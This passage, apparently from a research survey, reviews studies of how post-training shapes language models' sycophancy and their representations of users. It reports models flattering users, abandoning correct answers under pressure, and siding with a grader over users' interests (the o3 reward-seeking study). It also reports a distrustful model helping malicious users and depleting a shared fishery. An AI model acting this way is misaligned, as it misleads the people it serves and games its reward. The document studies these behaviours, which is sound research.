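The models trained entirely on the exploitative set also attributed bad intentions to the senders of 78% of harmless requests, while the other models did so for at most 2%. For requests that could serve good or bad purposes, the figure was 99% whether the user's earlier requests had been well-meaning or exploitative, so the models no longer used that evidence about the user, at least on these requests.

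The model also showed distrust in a game where it could send part of $10 to another player, who received three times that amount and could return some of it. After a record of ten exchanges in which the player had returned little, the model sent an average of $0.08 when a person decided how much to return and $7.19 when a random device did. In a simulated fishery, replacing one of five cooperative agents with a model from the exploitative set led all 15 groups to exhaust the fish within a year. With a replacement from the helpful set, 14 of 15 groups lasted the year.

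Changed beliefs about users can't explain all of this behaviour. A model that only distrusted people should help malicious users less, but this one helped them more, scoring 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.03 for the original model. The documents seem to have changed how the model behaves as well as how it views others. The model more often assumed that users wanted validation, but it wasn't more sycophantic.

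Kumar and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Removing the descriptions of how assistants behave from the exploitative set barely changed its effect on beliefs. After training on text about misaligned AI, by contrast, endorsement of the claims about exploitative users was only 7.8%. The effect on beliefs also appeared in OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, but some of the behaviour differed. In the money game, for instance, the distrustful OLMo model sent less than the trusting one but predicted it would get slightly more back.

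In an exploratory analysis, the same paper compares OLMo before and after ordinary post-training. The earlier checkpoint, given a little conversational SFT so it could answer questions, described users as mainly wanting to complete tasks. The final instruct model emphasized users' own advancement. Ordinary post-training may therefore change the goals a model attributes to users, though this comparison doesn't show which model's description is more accurate.

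### Which effects come from post-training itself?

Experiments by Yuan and colleagues and by Jang and colleagues suggest that almost any training that favors some replies over others distorts or narrows a model's range of answers, though this need not make the model worse at reading a particular message.

The other effects depend on what developers train for. The two flight models were trained with the same procedure and differed only in which answers they learned to copy, yet one used its beliefs about the user far more than the other. The copies of Qwen3-32B differed only in the motives their training documents attributed to users, and they learned opposite views of people. Centaur became better at predicting people because it was trained on human choices. Training for safety, correct answers and warmth is therefore likely to affect user representations in different ways.

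*Social Priors* also makes the division between pretraining and post-training less clear. Its models learned from documents, much as a base model does, so the same text could have similar effects in pretraining data. Developers who publish reports on the misuse of their assistants may already be adding such text to the web.

None of these experiments shows that post-training in itself erases a representation of users. They can't rule it out either, because most of them change one part of the training in a model that is already an assistant, while commercial training combines many parts that may interact. Separating the effects of these parts would require training one base model with every combination of them and testing each version on the same users. With five parts, each either included or left out, and three random seeds per combination, that would take 96 training runs.

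## Sycophancy before and after preference training

Comparisons of checkpoints show that base models already lean towards a claim that a user puts in the prompt. Dropping a correct answer when a user objects seems to come mostly from post-training, though often from SFT rather than preference training. Preference training can then strengthen or weaken either tendency, depending on the data. It is often blamed for sycophancy because people tend to prefer replies that agree with them.

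In nearly all of these tests, an invented user states a view outright. The tests measure how a model responds to a view written in the message, and are much weaker evidence of whether it can infer one that the user hasn't stated.

### An early disagreement

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) uses questions in which users first introduce themselves. One user, Alice, researches natural language processing and thinks her field is making remarkable progress. She asks whether the assistant agrees that most recent work on text generation is on the wrong track. The sycophantic answer is "Disagree", because it fits her optimism about the field. Larger models matched the user's view more often. The amount of RLHF made little difference, and even models with no RLHF matched the user's view. Perez and colleagues thought this was perhaps to be expected,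 since people on discussion sites often talk to others who share their views.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2023), in *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*, asked OpenAI's models the same research questions and got a different result. The base models davinci and davinci-002 gave the user's view average probabilities of 53.7% and 53.5%, where 50% would mean no tendency to agree. Two tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic.

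The difference in scoring doesn't seem to explain the conflict. Perez and colleagues counted how often the matching answer was the more probable one, while nostalgebraist averaged its probability. A model that always gave the matching answer a probability of 55% would score 100% by the count and 55% by the average. When nostalgebraist switched to the count, the results barely changed. The replication had also left out the words "I believe the best answer is" from the end of Anthropic's prompt. Adding them moved davinci to 56.7% and davinci-002 to 52.6%. Perez said Anthropic had not already tuned its starting models to imitate a polite assistant, a possibility some readers had raised.

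The most likely remaining explanation is that the two companies' base models were trained on different text and so assigned different probabilities to people agreeing in a dialogue. Nobody outside the companies could check this, and later studies used open models with a checkpoint from every training stage.

### The same models at each stage

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three such models. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer about mathematics or medicine as a user's objections escalate. An opinion test uses questions from Perez and colleagues. ELEPHANT gives the model requests for advice and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and measures how often it comforts the writer, avoids direct guidance or accepts the writer's framing.

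| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
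| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the rise on the other two tests came before preference training, and OLMo 3's largest increase on opinions came after it, in the stage that rewards checkable answers. This is fairly strong evidence that preference training isn't the main source of sycophancy in these models. Human preferences may still have contributed, because assistants that had gone through preference training wrote many of the SFT examples.

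ELEPHANT comes closest to testing an unstated state, because people who ask whether they behaved badly often want reassurance but rarely say so. However, a model that reassures everyone will score high without detecting who wants reassurance.

Surprisingly, the base models are the most sycophantic in the SycEval rows. One possible reason is that they favor their original answers less strongly. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) separated the strength of this preference from the effect of a user's suggestion, using 13 checkpoints of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For a multiple-choice question, they measured the model's lead, ln(*p*(own answer)/*p*(suggested answer)), with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". The "push" is the amount by which that sentence reduces the lead. The answer changes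 to B only if the push is at least as large as the original lead.

Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 0.60 and answer B 0.20, a lead of 1.1 in log-odds. Its tuned version gives them 0.95 and 0.01, a lead of about 4.6. If a user's claim shifts both models by 2 toward B, the base model changes its answer and the tuned model does not. Post-training made the lead two to twenty times larger, so tuned models changed their answers less often in this test, even though they gave the user's claim no less weight.

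Every base model already gave more weight to some sources than others, such as a professor over a stranger who is usually wrong. Across ten such comparisons on four datasets, the same source had more influence on both the base model and its released version in 196 of 200 cases. This fits with *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, in which most of the attention heads behind sycophantic agreement were already present in the base model. But much of the influence has little to do with the source's credibility, since a sentence that only mentioned option B, without endorsing it, had at least half the effect of the professor's claim.

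The results differed in conversation, when the user responded to the model's answer with, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their correct answers and almost never changed the 20% they held most firmly. Released models changed more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones. In Tülu 3, this tendency was strongest in the SFT checkpoint and DPO reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

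When the user named another answer in that second turn, tuned models switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. Several models gave up their most confident answers almost as often as their least confident ones. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model weighing evidence would be less likely to give up its most confident answers.

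Part of the base models' resistance may be just repetition. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) also found that base models kept their stance better than tuned models after one objection, but they tended to repeat the same output over later turns of a debate. On questions with false assumptions, base and tuned models did not clearly differ.

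Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Yao and colleagues about suggestions in the prompt. Across seven kinds of misleading cue, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B switched to the wrong answer 11 times and the tuned version about 5,950 times. Three other families showed the same pattern, while Qwen2.5's base model switched more often than its tuned version. These figures are totals, and they include only questions the model answered correctly without the cue, so a base model that handled the prompt badly had fewer chances to switch. Only one of the seven cues was a user's suggestion. These differences may explain the conflict between the two papers, but nobody has tested that.

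Base models are no longer cleanly separate from tuned ones. Qwen's developers, for example, used tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tracked 741 checkpoints of 30 models and found that such data can increase sycophancy. In one of their scenarios, a person has put peanuts in cookies for a friend who is deathly allergic to nuts. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict ("wrong") themselves, then compared how often the model changed it after the user disagreed and after a neutral remark. In OLMo 3 7B, the difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, when the developers added instruction-style text late in pretraining.

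Most of the 30 models already yielded to users before post-training, which then changed the average strength of yielding by a median of 11 points, up or down. This contradicts Yao and colleagues less than it seems to, because the base models here were defending moral verdicts they hadn't chosen. Post-training determined which questions a model yielded on. For Tülu 3 8B, using the model's own DPO checkpoint to predict those questions removed 85% of the remaining error, while using another model tuned from the same base removed only 19%. Two assistants with the same base model and similar average scores may therefore yield on quite different questions.

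### What people prefer

The case against preference training began with *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which analyzed 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's public preference data. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a regression estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of those choices. But no feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also favored truthful replies.

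The list had separate features for matching views that the user stated and views that the user only implied. The two features occurred together so often that the researchers could report only their combined effect, so the data can't show whether people reward a model for picking up a view they only hint at.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began.

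A higher win rate for agreement isn't necessarily a fault, because users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded both the users' claims and the replies in three sets of human judgments. In all three, people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 points in the data Sharma and colleagues had used, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (where people vote between two models' answers), and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries.

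The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, as with valid factual claims. Chatbot Arena had a worrying exception, a gap of 23.4 points when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, compared with −2.3 in Community Alignment. So preference data can contain a signal that could teach a model to flatter people, but the signal is uneven, and how much of it a model is trained on depends largely on which data the developer chooses.

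### How a small preference becomes a large one

Weak preferences can still have large effects. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the formula for the ideal result of RLHF, which also helped to explain tuned models' predictions in bargaining games. In their notation, with *y* for the reply and *x* for the prompt, it is

π(*y*|*x*) ∝ π_base(*y*|*x*) · exp(β · *r*(*x*, *y*)).

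Here a larger β means stronger optimization, the reverse of its earlier meaning. The symbol π_base refers to the model that preference training starts from, which has usually already had SFT.

Suppose a user states something false, and the starting model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user the other 70%. Every agreeing reply gets 0.5 more reward than every correction, and β is 4. The odds of agreement start at 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Training multiplies them by exp(4 × 0.5), about 7.39, which gives 3.17. This raises the rate of agreement to 76%.

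A reward model would learn a reward gap of 0.5 from judges who chose the agreeing reply 62% of the time. Preference training has turned that modest majority into a strong tendency to agree. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time beforehand, the same training would have raised agreement to just 7%, so a model that already assigns nearly all its probability to the true reply is largely protected.

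Real replies earn different rewards, so in general, agreement increases exactly when the average of exp(β*r*) is higher among agreeing replies than among corrections. With weak optimization, this amounts to comparing the two groups' average rewards, but with strong optimization, a few replies with very high rewards can determine whether agreement increases.

For example, suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, while 90% of agreeing replies get 0 and the other 10%, which are more charming, get 2. Corrections have the higher average reward, 1 against 0.2. With β at 1, agreement falls from 30% to 21%. With β at 4, it rises to 70%, because training now concentrates on the charming replies. A developer who checked only the average rewards would expect sycophancy to fall in both cases.

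To see how often the condition holds, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a tuned model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the others.

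These results support the theory's prediction about direction. On most prompts, the reward was higher for replies that corrected the user than for replies that agreed, which helps to explain why preference training lowers sycophancy in some models. The researchers instructed a model to write both kinds of reply, so the proportions may differ for replies a model would write without such instructions.

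Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false view. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is

λ = max{0, (1/β) · ln(*m*_agree/*m*_correct)},

where each *m* is the average of exp(β*r*) for that group of replies. In the first example λ is 0.5, which cancels the reward gap and keeps agreement at 30%. Of all the policies that don't increase agreement, the result is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced.

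The team derived this correction but did not train a model with it, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. Even in theory, the correction does nothing about sycophancy the model already has after SFT, and it requires detecting both the user's view and the reply's agreement with it. That is hard when the view is only implied, as when a user asks why all the experts lie about climate change.

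### Learning to give way from neutral data

Preference training can make a model more sycophantic even when the training data doesn't favor agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B abandoned correct answers in 12% of challenges after SFT and 32% after DPO. Yet only 11 of the roughly 260,000 DPO examples involved a user correcting a fact. When exactly one of two replies endorsed a user's false premise, the data favored that reply only 10.6% of the time.

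The cause was which model had written the replies. In half of the data, the preferred reply always came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model gives in to users 22.5 times as often, and training on these preferences taught the trained model to resemble it, including in this habit. DPO on this half of the data gave a sycophancy rate of 35%. Swapping the labels, so that the smaller model's replies were preferred, lowered the rate to 0.6%.

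Across 15 DPO runs with different pairs of models, the log ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the result. Six other methods that contrast preferred and rejected replies had effects at least as large as DPO's. SFT on the preferred replies alone produced less than half the increase.

This is the best evidence that preference training can cause sycophancy, because the team changed only the preference data and kept the rest of the training the same. The theory's formula still applies, since DPO in effect rewards whatever the preferred model does more often than the rejected one. But in OLMo 3, that reward came from a difference between the two models, and the data did not favor agreement in general.

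Yang and colleagues measured a rise of only 3.3 points for the same model at the same training stage. The objections they used escalated and cited sources, and the model already gave way to them 60% of the time after SFT. Blank and colleagues used mostly brief challenges, on questions that every model they studied had answered correctly. If a model already fails a test often, the test may be poor at detecting that further training made the model worse.

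### Does rewarding sycophancy reward understanding the user?

Different forms of sycophancy require different information about the user. Suppose that half the people who ask about a mole hope to hear that it is harmless, and the other half are convinced that it is cancer and want that confirmed. A model that can't tell the two groups apart will please only about half of them, while a model that detects which answer each person wants can please them all. Rewarding agreement with each user's view therefore favors detecting that view.

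By contrast, a model that opens every reply with praise such as "What a thoughtful question" gets the same reward from both groups without representing anything about either. Rewarding such praise gives the model no incentive to infer what a user feels, but it doesn't penalize the model for representing those feelings either. Neither form of sycophancy therefore requires erasing information about the user. At most, a model that praises everyone might stop using that information.

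In Sharma and colleagues' tests, assistants gave more positive feedback on the same poem or argument when the user said they liked it, and more negative feedback when the user said they disliked it. Because these preferences were stated outright, the models did not have to infer them.

Giving a model more information about its user can also make it more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user directly before the question and tested 14 models on 3,298 messages that invited inappropriate agreement. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A conversation with a very different person also raised it, while a long piece of impersonal text slightly lowered it. Accurate information about the user therefore explains only part of the effect, and context that suggests a particular person may be enough to make a model more agreeable.

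All 14 models were tuned. To test whether preference training makes models better at detecting users' views, researchers could give matched checkpoints messages that only hint at a view, then check whether later checkpoints more often agree with the user's actual view or just agree more in general.

### Training for warmth

Developers also train assistants to sound caring, which might make them more attentive to a user's feelings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested what else this training changes in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They took 3,667 replies from real chatbot conversations, had a model rewrite each one to be warmer while keeping its content, and used SFT to train five models on the rewritten replies. All five, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, were already assistants, so the study compares tuned models with warmer versions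 of themselves. *Nature* published the paper in April 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

The original models made errors on 4–35% of questions, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The next table shows how the gap between warm and original models depended on what the user disclosed.

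| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.8 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness made no significant difference. Training two models the same way on cold, blunt replies didn't cause the problem. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models mostly kept their scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, so their errors probably weren't due to lost knowledge.

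When users were sad, the warm models' accuracy fell more than the original models' did, which is hard to explain if the warm models had lost track of how users felt. But these users stated their feelings in a sentence that the researchers had added, so the experiment can't show how a warm model would treat a sad user who didn't mention it.

### Pleasing whoever gives the reward

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product involved users' ratings. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had become absurdly flattering. The company restored an earlier version within days and later published a detailed explanation.

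According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary of the case, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to overtraining on short-term feedback, specifically users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Adding this reward had weakened the influence of other rewards that had kept sycophancy in check. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but they had no instructions to look for sycophancy. Users in trials liked the update, and OpenAI launched it.

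OpenAI's account fits the theory of amplification, in which only the total reward for agreement matters, so weakening an opposing reward can be as harmful as adding a bad one. It also fits a conjecture by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply, because people with a mistaken belief tend to favor answers that share it. But OpenAI gave this explanation after the fact, without a controlled comparison. The account describes the model's behavior and includes no measurement of what the model represented about its users.

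The judge a model tries to please may be a grader rather than the user. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from successive points in a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. A model with this tendency will be sycophantic when the grader rewards agreement with the user. If the grader checks only a final answer, the model could ignore a user's wishes even though it represents them accurately.

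## What a model represents when it gives a sycophantic answer

A model may give a sycophantic answer because it has misread the user, for example by inferring that someone who wants an honest opinion wants comfort. Or it may read the user correctly but give that reading too much weight.

On factual questions, most of the evidence points to overweighting. On personal advice, the evidence is mixed. Models probably overestimate how often people want validation, but they also withhold criticism when they have correct information about how a user feels. Only Sofroniew and colleagues compared a base model with its own tuned version, but they tested how steering affects sycophancy only in the tuned one. These studies therefore show more about how sycophancy works in assistants than about what post-training contributed.

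### Where a user's opinion takes over

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models with about 7 billion parameters each multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. When they added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer, such as "I believe the right answer is B", the models chose that answer 63.7% of the time on average. This figure somewhat overstates sycophancy because it includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway.

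The team then examined two tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with the logit lens, a method that converts each layer's activations into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. They scored each option *x* by where its logit *l* (the raw score behind its probability) fell between the lowest and highest of the four:

(*l*_x − *l*_min) / (*l*_max − *l*_min)

If the logits run from 2 to 8, an option with a logit of 5 scores 0.5.

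In Llama, the right answer and the user's answer scored about the same through the first ten layers. The right answer then moved ahead if the prompt contained no opinion. When the prompt did include an opinion, the user's answer moved ahead at around layer 19, and the right answer never had a clear lead. The opinion seems to stop the model from settling on the right answer, rather than overturning an answer it had already reached. In Qwen, the shift to the user's answer came at around layer 22.

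Copying activations from prompts without an opinion into prompts with one made both models less sycophantic, and copying in the opposite direction made them more sycophantic. But the copying took place at layer 32 of 32 in Llama and layer 27 of 28 in Qwen. Activations so close to the output nearly determine the answer, so this experiment reveals little about where the conflict arises.

The researchers also varied the speaker's expertise and whether the speaker was the user ("I believe") or someone else ("they believe"). The table shows how often each model chose the speaker's wrong answer.

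| Model | "I", beginner | "I", expert | "They", beginner | "They", expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 43.0% | 39.5% | 23.5% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 48.7% | 45.8% | 23.9% | 35.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 62.6% | 61.9% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B Instruct | 77.9% | 77.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 51.3% | 58.5% | 45.8% | 47.9% |
| OPT 6.7B | 65.0% | 64.3% | 43.1% | 42.7% |
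| Falcon 7B | 91.2% | 88.1% | 77.0% | 70.6% |

First-person wording raised agreement by 13.6 points on average. Wang and colleagues also conclude that claimed expertise hardly matters, because the models don't represent it. The first-person results mostly fit that conclusion, although Pythia's agreement rose by 7 points when the user claimed to be an expert.

In the third-person results, all four instruct models agreed with experts more often than with beginners, by 6 to 11 points, which they couldn't do without representing expertise in some form. These models can probably represent a speaker's expertise but mostly fail to use it when the speaker is the user.

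The team found that average activations for the three levels of expertise pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of at least 0.90. But they compared these averages only along the main directions in which the activations varied. A large difference, such as whether the prompt described the speaker at all, could dominate those directions and hide a smaller difference between levels of expertise. A trained probe would be a better test, especially since Choi and colleagues decoded many user traits from the same Llama model.

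Pythia, OPT and Falcon are presumably base models, since the paper doesn't label them "Instruct". They also agreed with users often, which suggests that a model doesn't need post-training to defer to a stated opinion. Unlike the instruct models, they didn't consistently favor third-person experts. Tuning might teach models this preference, but these models are also older and from other families, and Yao and colleagues found that newer base models already gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger.

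### Evidence or approval?

Users are often right, so a model should give their opinions some weight. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives its own answer a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. The user prefers the other answer, and users are right 60% of the time on such questions, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The model should divide its odds by 1.5, which leaves 6 to 1, or 86%. Overweighting means dividing by too much:

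new odds = old odds / (odds that the user is right)^*w*

The correct weight *w* is 1. If *w* is 6, the model divides 9 by 1.5⁶ (about 11.4). Its confidence in its own answer falls to 44%, and it switches to the user's answer.

*BASIL* (2025) measures sycophancy against a Bayesian standard like this one. It compares a model's stated beliefs when the prompt contains no opinion, a third party's opinion, or the user's own opinion. This separates the effect of seeing an opinion from the extra effect of that opinion being the user's.

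*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that factual sycophancy comes mostly from giving too much weight to claims in the prompt, and has less to do with pleasing the user than researchers usually assume. The study tested four leading tuned models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on questions they had already answered correctly, this time adding a claim that a plausible wrong answer was right.

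The models adopted a wrong answer far more often when it came from a credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it was the user's own belief. The higher a source's stated accuracy, the more often the models followed it. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer switched to the source's more often than to the user's. But an unsupported claim influenced the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

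To test whether models were seeking approval, the researchers told them either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. In both cases, the prompt said that only factual correctness would affect the score. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount either way, and a separate check confirmed that the models understood who would see the answer. This is evidence that the models weren't adjusting their answers to please a particular reader. But preference training could still have created a habit of agreeing that persists even when the user won't see the answer.

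Sycophancy and openness to correction also rose and fell together. In a broader test, half of the suggested answers were right and corrected a mistake the model had made. Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and 27% of those from reliable sources, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 therefore looks less sycophantic partly because it also resists good corrections.

Instructions against sycophancy lowered both rates, and the two reductions were correlated at 0.87 across the leading models. In open models, removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less responsive to reliable corrections. Reducing sycophancy in these ways may make a model less likely to change its answers without making it better at judging evidence.

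### Do models misjudge what people want?

Requests for personal advice often contain no factual claim that a model could give too much weight. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) propose in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* that models flatter people because they wrongly assume that people want reassurance. When the team asked tuned models to describe users who had written about personal problems, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions.

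The team then had models score nine assumptions about each user, such as whether the person wanted emotional support or information. They trained probes to predict these scores from the activations of two Llama instruct models and steered the models along the probes' directions. Replies became more validating and less direct when the team strengthened the assumption that the user wanted comfort or validation, and less validating when they strengthened the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help. Contrary to the team's expectation, strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made replies less direct.

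Steering had only small and inconsistent effects on factual sycophancy, which is some evidence that factual sycophancy and sycophancy in personal advice have different causes. However, steering along a direction associated with "this user wants comfort" may make a model write comforting text regardless of what the model represents about the user. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their directions may capture related features of language.

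The team used a survey to test whether these assumptions are wrong. Some participants imagined asking an AI a question and chose what they would mainly expect from it. Others read the same questions and chose what the asker was mainly seeking from another person. The table shows how often each group chose validation or emotional support over information.

| Questions | Asking an AI | Asking a person |
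|---|---|---|
| Written to hint at a wish for validation | 58% | 94% |
| Reddit posts asking whether the writer was in the wrong | 54% | 68% |

The team concludes that models learn norms from human conversation and don't adjust for what people expect from an AI. But even when participants imagined asking an AI, more than half of their answers were validation or emotional support. A model that assumed the user wanted support would be right more often than not on these questions. The survey also asked one group what they expected and the other what someone wanted, and people may want more comfort from an AI than they expect to get. The results suggest that models overestimate how often users want support but don't show that a model misread any particular person, because the researchers didn't ask the people who wrote the posts what they wanted.

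A model that assumes someone wants validation isn't necessarily sycophantic. Kumar and colleagues' distrustful version of Qwen3-32B made this assumption more often, yet it scored lowest of the versions they tested on all three measures of social sycophancy. It described one user as treating a task "as a tool for emotional leverage". This model probably responded to a perceived wish for validation with suspicion, where an ordinary assistant might respond with support.

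### Accurate readings and worse answers

In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested whether models hold back criticism they would otherwise give. They showed seven tuned models the same Reddit posts in two ways, first asking for an evaluation of an unnamed narrator's behaviour, then sending the post as the user's own message with no instructions. In one post, a juror recognizes the defendant as someone he disliked in college, keeps quiet about it and pushes for a conviction. One model called the narrator's actions highly unethical when asked to evaluate them, but when the post came from the user, it said only that it might have been better to mention the connection.

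Models that had judged the narrator to be in the wrong dropped that judgment in 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of their replies to the user. Changes in the other direction were much rarer, so random variation between replies can't explain the difference. Some of the difference may be because only the request about the narrator explicitly asked for an evaluation.

The team's other experiment avoids this problem by leaving the post unchanged and adding information about the user's recent mood. The added information increased Gemini 2.5 Flash's sycophancy by 17 to 25 percentage points on posts about personal conflicts. Across the models, loneliness and distress had the largest effects. Models often avoided giving a judgment instead of openly agreeing with the user.

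The prompt correctly stated the user's mood, so misreading it can't explain the result, and the study doesn't test whether a model would have inferred it. These models could still have misjudged what a lonely person wants to hear, and this design can't separate that from overweighting.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, come closer to measuring unstated states. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for their ordinary questions, sending 90 on average. GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 then guessed each student's political views from the conversations, and the students rated the guesses from −2 (very inaccurate) to 2 (very accurate), with 0 if the model made no guess. The students also rated, from 1 to 4, how closely explanations of government policies matched their views. Each explanation came in two versions,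 one written with access to the student's conversations and one without. The researchers fitted a regression of the form

match = β₁ · context + β₂ · context · understanding + other terms,

where "context" is 1 if the model had the conversations and 0 if it didn't.

Access to the conversations alone made no significant difference (β₁), but each extra point of understanding raised the match between the model's explanations and the student's views by 0.20 points for Claude and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini (β₂). When the model's guess was very accurate, the match was therefore about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini than when the model made no guess. This is probably the best evidence that models mirror people's views more when they infer them correctly, because the users were real and could judge the guesses themselves.

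This is still a correlation. The same students rated both the guesses and the explanations, so those who readily see their own views in a text may have rated both highly. An explanation that matches someone's politics can also be true, and the harm comes when a model leaves out considerations the person ought to hear.

In personal advice, by contrast, how accurately a model described the user's personality had no significant effect on how often it agreed excessively. The team used ten scenarios in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. A short profile of the user raised the rate of sycophantic replies by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, but had no significant effect on GPT-5.1. Even artificial conversations containing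 nothing about the user raised the rate by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini. A model can excuse a user's behaviour without knowing much about them, whereas it has to infer their views to mirror them.

### The assistant's own tone

A sycophantic answer may also reflect how the assistant is responding and have little to do with what the model represents about the user. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with emotion vectors in conversations where it could give in to the user or hold its position. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic, while subtracting any of them made it less sycophantic but harsher.

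In one conversation, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters and was now afraid to paint any. Without steering, Claude politely explained how coincidences can look like predictions and suggested a test. With the "loving" vector added, Claude called the user's ability a gift and encouraged them to paint hopeful scenes. With that vector subtracted, Claude rejected the belief more bluntly, and with the "calm" vector subtracted, it told the user to see a psychiatrist immediately.

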